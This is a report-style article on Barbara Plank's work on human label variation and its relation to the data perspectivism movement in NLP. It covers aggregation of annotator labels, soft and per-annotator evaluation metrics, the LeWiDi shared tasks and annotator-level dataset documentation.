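# Barbara Plank and data perspectivism in natural language processing

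## Data perspectivism and Barbara Plank's place in it

Data perspectivism is an approach in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for working with human language. NLP systems learn largely from texts that people have labelled, and people often label the same text differently. Researchers usually merge these labels into one correct answer. Perspectivists keep the differing labels to represent the different ways people see a text. The approach got its name and its manifesto at the start of the 2020s, mostly from researchers at Italian universities.

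Barbara Plank, a professor at LMU Munich, works on the same problem. In 2021 she co-wrote a paper on disagreement and evaluation with Valerio Basile of the University of Turin, a leading figure in the movement. In 2022 she proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in how people label the same item. Perspectivists have since adopted the term, though it covers more than they usually mean by "perspective".

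### How a dataset gets its gold labels

To make a labelled dataset, a team picks some texts, decides what to look for in them (offensive language, say), writes a list of permitted labels with guidelines for using them, and gives the texts to several annotators. These may be experts, students or paid crowdworkers. The team measures how far the annotators agree, then combines their labels for each text into one, the gold label. Perspectivists object to this last step, called aggregation. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the movement's work, describes this sequence. Developers train a model to reproduce gold labels and score it on how often it succeeds.

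Some teams aggregate labels by having annotators discuss contested cases until they agree. Others take a majority vote, which Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call the most frequent, fastest and cheapest method.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) includes an example that shows what a majority vote leaves out. Someone asks, "Hey. Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent." Annotators must decide whether the reply means yes or no. Suppose three choose "no" and two choose "yes" because they think "just" plays down the trouble. The gold label is then "no", the same as if all five had chosen it. People who use the dataset later cannot tell whether the vote was close or unanimous, or whether the same two annotators consistently read such replies differently from the others.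 A model that answers "yes" also loses as many points as it would for getting an unambiguous question wrong.

Cabitza and colleagues give two examples from their own research of how poorly a majority can represent the people who voted. In a study of emotion recognition, annotators agreed with the majority label less than half the time on average. In a radiological study, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and none of them sided with the majority in more than 89% of cases. A scan usually has a right answer even when doctors disagree about it, and Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that on hard cases most annotators may be wrong and the real experts a minority. That is a reason to distrust the majority vote, but it doesn't show that every diagnosis was equally good.

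### Disagreement in natural language inference

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested the standard defence of aggregation, that differing labels are mostly noise, which averages out once enough people have voted. They studied natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral. Their instructions to annotators used the sentence "A woman is on a beach with her feet in the water," which entails that she is outside, contradicts the claim that she is in her living room, and is neutral on whether she has brown hair. The field's working definition of entailment, from 2006, relies on what a human reader would typically infer. If readers persistently disagree about a pair of sentences, that calls into question the definition as well as the data.

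Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing NLI datasets and showed every pair to 50 crowdworkers, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". They excluded annotators whose answers correlated poorly with everyone else's or who had too few usable answers. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each.

If disagreement is noise, the judgements on a pair should scatter around one central value in a bell curve. For each pair, the two researchers set ten judgements aside and fitted the rest with both a single bell curve and a mixture that could contain several. They then compared how well each predicted the ten held-back judgements, because a mixture will nearly always fit its own training data well. One curve was enough for most pairs, so most pairs had a consensus answer. For 20% of pairs, the mixture had a substantial second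 curve, with more than a fifth of the weight. A third curve was rare. The splits they looked at had recognisable linguistic causes. For instance, annotators differed over whether swatting something has to be forceful, and over whether to accept that something happened when somebody "confesses that" it did.

Plank cites this result as plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. "At least" seems fair, since a smaller second group of annotators would have fallen below the cut-off. "Plausible" needs more evidence, because a second cluster that reappears in held-out judgements rules out random slips but not a misunderstanding shared by many annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski rely on the examples to argue that both readings are legitimate, and these are persuasive but few.

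They also addressed the objection that people disagree only because an isolated sentence leaves them to imagine the context. In a second experiment, annotators judged single words, then whole sentences, then a sentence against a full paragraph. The variance of their answers rose with each step, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the increase, and the researchers call the experiment exploratory. But fatigue should spread answers out without sorting them into clusters, and the mixture's advantage over the single curve also grew, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, before levelling off.

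In their last test, they checked whether the probabilities a classifier gives to each label capture human disagreement without being trained to. They trained BERT, then a leading language model, on the datasets' gold labels and looked only at pairs where its top answer matched the human majority. Its probabilities still resembled the annotators' labels poorly. The mismatch, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.37, where chance alone would have produced about 0.03. BERT is long out of date, and the figure is no guide to current models. The result also led them to propose that researchers score NLI models on how well they predict the whole spread of human judgements, and this proposal has lasted better.

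### The Perspectivist Data Manifesto

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted to change how researchers evaluate one task, while the people behind the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, published online, wanted to change habits across the whole field. Frenda and colleagues, a group of eight that includes Basile and Gavin Abercrombie of Heriot-Watt University, describe the manifesto as a statement of their own ideas. The biography attached to Basile (2024), *Modeling and Evaluation for Perspectivist NLP*, lists him "among the main proponents". The manifesto existed by February 2022, when Basile gave a talk on it that the Portuguese AI association announced as *The Perspectivist Approach to Natural Language Processing*.

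The manifesto asks other researchers not to publish datasets with only aggregated labels, to recommend perspectivist methods to colleagues and in the footnotes of their papers, and to send in links to relevant papers and to datasets with unaggregated labels (the individual labels each annotator gave). The only footnote in Basile's 2024 abstract gives the manifesto's address. People sent suggestions by email and on Twitter for about six months in 2022. Frenda and colleagues considered 40 publications from these suggestions, workshops and shared competitions, and included 37 in their survey.

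The reasoning behind these requests is partly ethical. Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, quotes the manifesto's central complaint, that "aggregation and harmonization destroy any personal opinion, nuance, and rich linguistic knowledge" that annotators bring from their different cultural and demographic backgrounds. Valette, a linguist, thinks this ethical argument is incomplete. Annotation is repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and can expose people to a great deal of hateful material, yet the manifesto mentions pay only in a footnote. On this view, publishing every annotator's label makes discrimination measurable but leaves working conditions unchanged. The criticism is correct, but it concerns what the manifesto omits and gives no reason to return to majority votes.

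Cabitza and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of perspectivism. A weak perspectivist collects labels from as many annotators as possible but may still combine them into one label per item, usually by some kind of vote. A meeting where experts discuss a case and agree on one answer also counts, provided that everyone could speak. A strong perspectivist keeps all the labels while training or testing the model. The easiest way to do this is to copy each training example once for every label it received, so that the reply about the agent would appear three times as "no" and twice as "yes". More elaborate methods train a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. Supporters favour the strong form partly because models trained this way reportedly predict better, and partly because they think such models can express minority views as well as the majority's.

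Frenda and colleagues define the weak form more narrowly, as collecting and analysing unaggregated labels, and do not mention a final vote. Under the original definition, a team can hire five annotators, take a vote, publish only the winning labels and still call itself weakly perspectivist, which is what the manifesto's first request is meant to prevent. The rest of this report uses the narrower definition.

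### Human label variation

Researchers in computer vision were writing about variation in annotation as "human uncertainty", those in human-computer interaction as "contested labels", and linguists as "hard cases", a line of work to which Plank had contributed in 2014. She proposed "human label variation" as a name for all of it and defined it as "plausible variation in annotation". She avoids "disagreement" because the word implies that the views cannot all hold. Often they can, as when two annotators read an ambiguous sentence differently and may both be right.

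The definition of human label variation excludes annotation errors, such as slips of attention, although these also produce differences between labels. Plank assumes that annotators usually give their best judgement and that the remaining variation comes from ambiguity in the text, an annotator's uncertainty, real disagreement, or a question with several correct answers. Valette's point about working conditions is a stronger objection here than it was against the manifesto, because he adds that tedious work can itself produce variation, and a tired annotator's labels look the same in the file as any others.

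Valette also accuses perspectivists of mistaking sincerity for truth, and he names Plank's paper among those that treat truth as relative. The charge does not fit her view well, because she accepts a single ground truth where annotators largely agree, as on whether a picture contains a bird or whether "learn" is a verb. She also counts some labels as errors, which she could not do if she thought every sincere label was true.

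The 2026 survey *Beyond Consensus* gives annotator identity and subjectivity as the core sources of disagreement in the perspectivist literature. A typical case is hate speech, where people may judge the same post differently because of who they are and what they have lived through. Plank's term covers that case, but it equally covers the split over "swat", which seems to be about the verb's meaning and which nobody has traced to the annotators' backgrounds or values. In 2022 she wrote that NLP research on the subject had fallen into at least three areas with little or no overlap: subjectivity, where she placed the manifesto; NLI, where she placed Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study; and work spanning language and computer vision.

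The two ideas overlap. Cabitza and colleagues list ambiguity and difficulty among the reasons annotators differ, and they also want perspectivism in medicine, where personal outlook is hardly the main concern. But for their survey, Frenda and colleagues selected work that aims to model people's points of view. They excluded work that uses disagreement mainly to build a better classifier, and they give a 2014 paper by Plank and co-authors as an example. Their glossary also cites 2014 work of hers in its entry on "label variation and disagreement", which includes differences caused by inattention and poor task design. Plank's own 2022 definition excludes these differences. Readers who see "label variation" in a perspectivist paper therefore have to check whether the term includes mistakes.

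Human label variation is probably best described as something found in data, and perspectivism as a programme for making use of it. The organisers of the movement's workshop use the terms in much the same way in their 2026 *Call for Papers*, where they cite Plank and write that perspectivist approaches "leverage human label variation" to account for the diversity of users. Other authors blur the distinction. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) describes the online list of datasets that Plank released with her 2022 paper as the largest release of perspectivist datasets to date, a description she had not used.

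### The NLPerspectives workshops

The movement's regular meeting is NLPerspectives, the Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP, which has been held alongside a larger conference every year since 2022. One of its stated aims is to continue the work of the manifesto by building a repository of datasets with unaggregated labels. The first edition met in Marseille in June 2022 and the second in Kraków in September 2023. Abercrombie, Basile, Sara Tonelli, Verena Rieser and Alexandra Uma edited the first edition's proceedings, which included Viridiano, Torrent and colleagues' *The Case for Perspective in Multimodal Datasets* (2022). The *Call for Papers (2023)* cited Plank's paper, then less than a year old, for the claim that subjective tasks may have no unique correct label.

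Plank's most visible role in the series was at the third edition, in Turin on 21 May 2024. NLPerspectives announced her as the keynote speaker, with a talk on label variation, model uncertainty and error detection, and as a panellist alongside Alicia Parrish of Google and Massimo Poesio of Queen Mary University of London. Valette presented his criticism of the movement at the same edition.

She has had no comparable part in running the workshops. She was not among the editors of the 2022 proceedings or the eight organisers of the 2023 workshop, and Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues edited the 2025 *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* without her. The programme for the fifth NLPerspectives workshop, held in Palma de Mallorca on 12 May 2026, listed Cabitza as keynote speaker, a panel without Plank, and 18 accepted papers, including a retrospective by Abercrombie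 on the workshop's first five years. Plank's documented ties to the movement are as a co-author, an invited speaker and a much-cited source.

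## Evaluating models against human disagreement

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile et al., 2021), which Plank co-wrote and which appeared in August 2021, urged NLP researchers to stop scoring models against a single correct answer. The paper lists its eight authors alphabetically, so the argument is not especially Basile's.

### The argument against a single truth

Basile and colleagues find two problems with test sets that give each item a single "gold" label, which is treated as the correct answer. Many items have more than one correct answer. Even when an item has only one, annotators often disagree about it, which makes it hard for researchers to choose the gold label. This second problem extends the argument to tasks that look objective, because annotators also disagree about parts of speech, which sense of a word a sentence uses, and whether two phrases refer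 to the same thing.

The paper traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context. Annotators differ in their opinions and values, and age, gender, education and culture account for only part of this. The data can be ambiguous or fit several labels at once, as a picture of several objects does. Context refers to the moment of annotation, since the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. *Beyond Consensus* cites later work by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four NLP tasks.

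Basile and colleagues include annotators' attention slips among the contextual causes of disagreement, whereas Plank's 2022 definition of human label variation excludes them. Such slips are a good reason to distrust a gold label, but they don't justify wanting a model to reproduce them. A score that compares a model's output with every label in the dataset rewards the model for reproducing these slips.

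Basile and colleagues cite machine translation as a precedent. A sentence has many good translations, and BLEU, a long-established automatic score, can compare a system's output with several reference translations at once. They argue that labelling tasks have the same problem, perhaps in a less extreme form. The comparison supports accepting more than one answer, but the soft evaluation they favour also requires a model to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. Under BLEU, a system can do well by matching one reference, even if few translators would have chosen that wording.

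Other researchers wanted to reduce disagreement instead. As Basile and colleagues summarise them, Bowman and Dahl (2021) proposed finding and eliminating biases and artefacts in datasets, while Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) proposed testing models only on "easy" items, where annotators largely agree. Basile and colleagues reply that this loses information, and that it is unnecessary because researchers already have ways to score models on disputed items. Models might score higher on the cleaned data, but those scores would not reflect what the task is really like.

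The argument that dropping disputed items loses information is strongest where disagreement has a pattern. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of tweets about immigration and Brexit that three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labelled for hate speech. Whenever the two groups split completely, the immigrants saw hate and the others did not. Six people can't represent two populations, but a test of easy items would drop these tweets. This argument works less well against Bowman and Dahl, since an artefact of how a team built its dataset isn't anybody's reading of a text. Methods for scoring disputed items exist, but that doesn't show the scores are any good.

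### Hard, soft and per-annotator scores

Hard evaluation compares a model's top label with the gold label. Its simplest measure is accuracy:

accuracy = (items where the top label matches the gold label) / (all items)

Many researchers instead use F1, which balances a model's false alarms against the cases it misses but relies on the same gold labels.

Soft evaluation compares two distributions. Let p(c) be the share of annotators who chose label c, and q(c) the probability that the model gives to it. Cross-entropy, summed over all the labels, is

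H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) ln q(c)

It grows quickly when a model gives a low probability to a label that many people chose. Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps between the two distributions:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

This runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose that 1% of annotators think one sentence entails another, 53% call the pair neutral and 46% see a contradiction. Two models make these predictions:

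| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Top label correct? | Cross-entropy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.46 | | | |
| Model A | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | Yes | 1.86 | 0.44 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.43 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Both models score the same on accuracy because both give "neutral" the highest probability. But model A gives a probability of only 0.02 to an answer that 46% of the annotators chose. This error contributes 1.80 of its 1.86 in cross-entropy (0.46 × −ln 0.02).

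In per-annotator evaluation, the model has to predict what each individual chose. If an item has a annotators, t(k) is the label from annotator k and m(k) is the model's prediction for that person, both coded as 0 or 1, then the error rate is

ER = (1/a) Σ |t(k) − m(k)|

For ratings on a scale, researchers also divide each gap between the predicted and actual rating by the length of the scale. A model can have a perfect soft score and the worst possible per-annotator score. For example, if two people find a reply ironic and two do not, a model can predict the even split but assign every person the wrong label, giving it a total variation distance of 0 and an error rate of 1.

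Basile argued for scoring models against individual annotators in a 2020 paper, *It's the End of the Gold Standard as We Know It*, and tested the idea by simulation. As Basile and colleagues describe it, he generated artificial labels, varying how ambiguous the task was and how strongly an annotator's background biased the answers. He then trained a separate model on each annotator's labels and averaged the models' accuracies. He could distinguish the effects of ambiguity from those of background, and the averaged score was more stable than the usual one. Since Basile had built the background bias into the data, the simulation shows that the method can detect such a bias, but not how common it is among real annotators.

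### Calibration to the majority label

A model's probabilities should also help people judge when to trust it. A well-calibrated classifier is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of the N items:

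ECE = Σ (items in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

A prediction normally counts as right if it matches the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022), which Plank co-wrote, showed why this is misleading. A model that reproduced the human distribution exactly on every item would give "neutral" a probability of 0.53 for the sentence pair above. Its top label would always match the majority, so its accuracy would be 100%, but its confidence would be much lower and it would count as badly calibrated. To improve its calibration score, it would have to become nearly certain about questions that divide people almost evenly.

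Baan and colleagues measured the effect on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item. A perfect copy of the human distribution had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, did better at 0.14, even though it chose the majority label for only 74% of pairs. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03. However, its average total variation distance from the human labels fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and it matched the human distribution almost perfectly on fewer pairs than before.

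ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which earlier annotators were closely divided, so the 0.25 applies to hard cases. A perfect copy of the human distribution has no calibration error on items where everyone agrees. Baan and colleagues propose instead measuring a model's distance from the human distribution on each item, which requires many labels per item. When opinion is almost evenly split, the share estimated from five annotators has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 annotators. With only five annotators, a model could predict the wider population well and still score badly. Baan and colleagues also warn that a single distribution may hide subgroups whose distributions differ.

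### Soft labels in training, gold labels in testing

In 2022 Plank complained that most papers introducing methods for learning from human label variation still scored them on gold labels. One of her examples was *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari et al., 2021), which she had co-written. But the 2021 position paper, which shares six authors with *Beyond Black & White*, lists it among the studies that had adopted soft evaluation.

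Plank's 2022 account is the correct one. Fornaciari and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the gold label and, as an additional task, the distribution of annotators' labels (soft labels). They used the soft labels only for training and reported accuracy and F1 against gold labels. They did not directly evaluate the distance between the predicted and human distributions because, they explained, such distances are hard to interpret. One of their test sets had no soft labels.

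The additional task helped the networks predict gold labels. Accuracy in part-of-speech tagging, measured by cross-validation, rose from 85.73% to as much as 86.76%. In deciding whether a stem belonged to a word, accuracy rose from 73.59% to as much as 77.09%, although F1 fell with two of the three training formulas. These figures don't measure how well the networks predicted disagreement.

Researchers continued to evaluate models against hard labels after Plank's complaint. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) built soft labels from annotators' disagreement, confidence and second choices, then reported improvements on a hard-label test set. They considered their tasks objective, and a gold label is easier to defend for such tasks than for hate speech.

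### The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks

The most sustained use of soft evaluation has been in a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi). Teams train systems on the same datasets and submit predictions for test items whose labels they haven't seen. Plank and Poesio helped organise all three editions.

The first shared task, in 2021, combined language and vision. Its tasks included tagging parts of speech in tweets, identifying humour and recognising objects in images. Basile and colleagues count five datasets, while the organisers count six in their later reports. The organisers used F1 for hard evaluation and cross-entropy for soft evaluation. Models that accounted for noise and disagreement had the best cross-entropy in nearly all cases. This is encouraging but hardly surprising, because training a model on the annotators' distributions teaches it to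 predict what the soft evaluation measures. More than 100 groups downloaded the data, but very few submitted predictions.

Plank used her 2022 paper to invite readers to the second edition, which attracted 30 teams. The organisers dropped vision and chose four subjective datasets:

- the 1,120 Brexit tweets;
- 943 Arabic tweets that a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman had labelled for sexism;
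- 4,050 conversations with chatbots, labelled for abuse;
- 10,753 English tweets that more than 800 crowdworkers had labelled for offensiveness.

Teams competed on cross-entropy, with F1 reported as extra information. The two rankings were broadly similar, with large exceptions. On the Arabic tweets, the two teams that tied for the best F1 came joint 14th on cross-entropy.

Leonardelli and colleagues also sorted the test items by how much annotators agreed. On the most disputed items, the better systems' hard labels were wrong 46% of the time. The systems may have handled these items badly, but a gold label that depends on one vote is also nearly arbitrary, and the organisers broke ties at random. Either way, a developer can learn very little from a hard score on such items. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman would remove these items, while Basile and colleagues would change the score.

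Vitsakis and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, predicted each annotator's labels separately before combining them, and finished 20th. They objected that cross-entropy favoured predicting the level of disagreement, so a system gained nothing directly from predicting who disagreed. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully explain their result. Their F1 on the Brexit tweets was 55.8, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 84.2.

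Cross-entropy has other drawbacks. Its lowest possible value depends on how much the annotators disagree. In the example above, an exact copy of the human distribution would score 0.740, barely below model B's 0.744. A perfect prediction for an item whose annotators split evenly between two labels scores 0.69, while a model that gives only 60% to a label everyone chose gets a seemingly better 0.51. This minimum is the same for every model on a given dataset, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it means scores can't be compared directly between datasets. Cross-entropy is also asymmetric, so swapping the human and predicted distributions changes the score.

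Rizzi and colleagues examined these problems in 2024. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), Rizzi's team found that cross-entropy had several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan distance (twice the total variation distance) and Euclidean distance suited tasks with two labels better. They also found that the metrics they studied had limitations for comparing models fairly on tasks with more than two labels.

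The 2025 organisers, including Plank and three others at LMU Munich, therefore replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for irony detection and an adapted version of it for NLI. For the other two datasets, in which annotators gave ratings on a scale, they chose Wasserstein distance because Manhattan distance ignores how far apart two ratings are. Suppose a quarter of annotators rate a remark 3 out of 6 for sarcasm. If one model moves their share to 4 and another moves it to 6, both have a Manhattan distance of 0.5. Wasserstein distance multiplies the share moved by how far it moves, giving 0.25 for the first model and 0.75 for the second.

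They also added a separate task with per-annotator scoring, the form of evaluation closest to strong perspectivism. Fifteen teams submitted predictions across the two tasks. The table compares the lowest per-annotator error with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Best error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, English | 7,036 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
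| Irony, nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase, English | 500 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| NLI, English (from the VariErr dataset) | 500 | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The gains were largest on the two datasets where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their choices in writing. The leading systems on these datasets used the explanations. An explanation written to justify a label can nearly reveal the label, so these results may be hard to repeat where annotators provide only labels. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, only the winning system was significantly better than the baseline.

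The top three systems overall first predicted each annotator's labels and then derived the distribution from them, which suggests that modelling individuals also helps with soft evaluation. The winning team gave a large language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. These examples produced large gains, while demographic information made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from including annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition measured how well systems predict the labels of people included in their training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that practical applications will probably need systems that can predict the labels of new people.

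### When disagreement affects a ranking

Developers often use evaluation to choose between systems, so it matters whether taking disagreement into account changes which system comes out ahead. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, studied how far rankings of AI systems depend on which annotators happen to judge them. Their method estimates how each annotator tends to err, for example by being too strict or too lenient. It then calculates the probability that a response is incorrect, partly correct or correct, and awards the average credit:

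credit = Σ (probability of each level) × (credit for that level)

With credits of 0, 0.5 and 1, a disputed response can receive an intermediate score, whereas a majority vote would put it in one category. The researchers repeatedly drew random subsets of annotators, ranked the systems again with each subset and measured how much each system's position varied.

The new method's benefit was clearest on MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of six chatbots in which annotators were unanimous about only 16.6% of responses. The average standard deviation of a chatbot's rank was 0.197 with the new method and 0.259 with majority voting. But with all the annotators included, both methods ranked the chatbots in the same order.

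The rankings never changed under either method on two datasets with more agreement, one on abuse in conversations and the other on the factual accuracy of summaries. Each included only two systems, which left little room for change. On a small set of medical summaries with two annotators and 78 labels, the new method was less stable than majority voting, at 0.587 against 0.503. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that modelling disagreement helps most when there is a lot of it, and caution that the method needs enough labels to estimate how reliable each annotator is.

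Their results support the 2021 paper's criticism of majority votes more than they support perspectivism. The method assumes that every response has one true level of correctness and treats departures from it as annotators' errors, so an annotator with a legitimate minority view would look unreliable.

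## Releasing every annotator's label and describing the annotators

Researchers can use soft or per-annotator evaluation only if a published dataset includes more than gold labels. In her 2022 paper, Plank asked dataset creators to release each annotator's labels, document how they made the dataset, and include as much metadata as possible.

### The three requests

Plank asks for individual labels, "even if only for a small subset of the data". A team that can afford only one annotator for most of its texts can still have several people label a sample and publish each person's labels.

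Plank recommends documenting datasets with data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018. A data statement is a short description, under fixed headings, that a team publishes with its dataset. The headings cover the reasons for choosing the texts, the variety of language, the writers or speakers, the situation in which they wrote or spoke, and the annotators. The team describes the annotators by details such as age, gender, ethnicity, native language and training. Plank also wants teams to describe the annotation process.

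Ideally, each item would have its own metadata. Plank's examples are the text's source and date, the annotators' identifiers and the completion time of each annotation. An identifier is a code, such as "annotator 17", that links all of one person's labels without naming them. She also encourages teams to publish background information about each annotator if they can do so responsibly.

Plank expects richer datasets to reveal more about what models can do and where they fail. They might also lead to algorithms that learn from fewer examples with more information about each. This second benefit is a hypothesis, and it matters because five labels for each of 1,000 texts cost about as much as one label for each of 5,000. She leaves open how to balance the number of texts against the number of annotators.

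### Two comments with the same vote

Suppose six annotators judge whether two comments about a religious minority are toxic. Three of them belong to the minority, and each comment gets three votes for "toxic".

| Annotator | Belongs to the minority? | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Toxic | Toxic |
| 2 | Yes | Toxic | Not toxic |
| 3 | Yes | Toxic | Not toxic |
| 4 | No | Not toxic | Toxic |
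| 5 | No | Not toxic | Toxic |
| 6 | No | Not toxic | Not toxic |

How much a reader learns about these comments depends on what the team releases. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail:

- **Gold labels only.** The vote is tied, so the team has to break the tie somehow, and the reader sees only the result.
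- **Label counts.** The reader sees that both comments divided the annotators three to three, but nothing distinguishes one comment from the other.
- **Individual labels with identifiers.** The reader sees that annotators 1, 2 and 3 voted together on comment A but not on comment B. Other comments may show that these three often agree, but not what they have in common.
- **Individual labels with backgrounds.** The reader sees that the vote on comment A followed membership of the minority. On comment B, one member and two non-members voted "toxic".

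One comment is still weak evidence of a difference between groups. If three "toxic" votes fell at random among six people, they would perfectly separate two groups of three in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, or 10%. Readers need to find the same pattern on many comments, and they need annotator identifiers to check that it doesn't come from one or two prolific annotators.

Prabhakaran and colleagues looked for such patterns in three existing datasets. They compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the task was to spot disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3. In a dataset of positive and negative sentiment, agreement was very low for about a third of the 1,481 annotators. Some of these annotators may have been careless or may have misunderstood the task.

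The sentiment dataset also included annotators' backgrounds. Black annotators agreed with the majority label less than white annotators did (an average of 0.37 versus 0.42). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), and its p-value of 0.02 would narrowly miss the stricter threshold that researchers usually apply when they run three tests. The reported test also implies 2,390 observations, which is more than the number of annotators. The study is therefore good evidence that majority labels fit many individuals badly but weaker evidence that they fit some groups worse, and neither claim could have been checked without individual labels.

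### The proposals Plank echoed

Plank presents her call for releasing individual labels as an echo of earlier ones. She credits Basile and colleagues' 2021 position paper, although it argued mainly for using such labels and set out no policy for releasing them. Her requests are much closer to those of Prabhakaran and colleagues, who ask teams to release individual labels, preferably anonymous, and to share annotators' social backgrounds where they can do so responsibly. They also ask teams to explain how they recruited annotators and assigned texts to them. Plank also asks for metadata about the texts and the labelling process, such as sources and completion times.

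She also cites *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021), which Prabhakaran co-wrote. It is more cautious about releasing information on individuals, and recommends that dataset developers "consider" including each annotator's responses alongside the gold label and publishing aggregate statistics about the pool of annotators. Such statistics protect privacy better than descriptions of each annotator. For the two comments above, they would show that half the annotators belonged to the minority, but not that the vote on comment A followed group membership. *Whose Ground Truth?* also covers decisions that Plank's list leaves out, including which annotators to recruit, which platform to use and how much to pay.

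### The dataset list and CrossRE

Plank released an online list with her paper of public datasets that have several annotators' labels per item, and invited others to add to it. At publication it contained 30 datasets, 27 for language and three for images. They covered subjects from parts of speech and grammatical errors to hate speech and medical images. The list is still in circulation, and Context Awesome's directory reproduces it in the entry *awesome-human-label-variation*.

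The number of datasets is a poor measure of how much variation they contain. Plank's own *CrossRE* (Bassignana and Plank, 2022), for example, is included because of a small subset. It is a dataset for relation extraction, the task of finding how the people, places and things in a sentence relate to each other, and has 5,265 sentences and 18,608 labelled relations. One linguist did nearly all the work over about five months, at a total cost of roughly $19,000, or about a dollar per relation. A second person labelled 72 sentences independently, and the team released both sets of labels for these.

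This is Plank's minimum in practice, and it shows how little researchers can learn from a small subset. The 72 sentences came from the last of five official rounds. Between rounds, the annotators discussed their differences and revised the guidelines, and by the last round they agreed on most labels. Researchers studying variation would probably have learned more from the earlier rounds.

The metadata was more useful. The linguist could explain a label in writing, mark a sentence as syntactically ambiguous or flag a label as uncertain, and used the uncertainty flag on 447 annotations. Bassignana and Plank then tested a model on the flagged items. Its F1 score in the natural science texts was 21 on uncertain items and 40 overall. In the texts on artificial intelligence, it was 27 on uncertain items and 45 overall. The flagged items seem to have been hard for the model too, at least in technical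 subjects outside the linguist's expertise. In politics and literature, where each test set had fewer than ten flagged items, the model did no worse on them. Flags like these can record doubt with only one annotator, but they can't show how a second person would have read the sentence.

### How often researchers do this now

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on documentation. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at major NLP venues between 2018 and 2025.

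| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper reports annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Paper reports annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Paper reports annotators' political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Team released its guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Team kept disagreement as soft labels | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Documentation has clearly improved, but more than nine in ten recent tasks still don't report the annotators' age or gender. The improvement can't be credited to Plank's 2022 paper, because scores for reporting had been rising since 2018 and rose more slowly after 2022. The field's main conferences also introduced a checklist that year that asks authors about annotation, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate effect from it.

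The audit's figure for soft labels counts teams that used a distribution as their final label. The audit did not measure how many teams published every individual label, which a team can do even if it takes a majority vote. For example, *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on manipulation and persuasion in teenagers' communication, takes its gold labels from a majority vote, but the release includes the annotation files, so anyone can reproduce the vote or replace it with another method.

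Annotators' backgrounds plausibly matter a great deal when labeling hate speech, but *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report no annotator demographics. Only 33 report age, and three report political leanings. Most of the datasets surveyed merge their annotators' labels, 48 of them by simple majority, and nine drop the items on which annotators disagreed.

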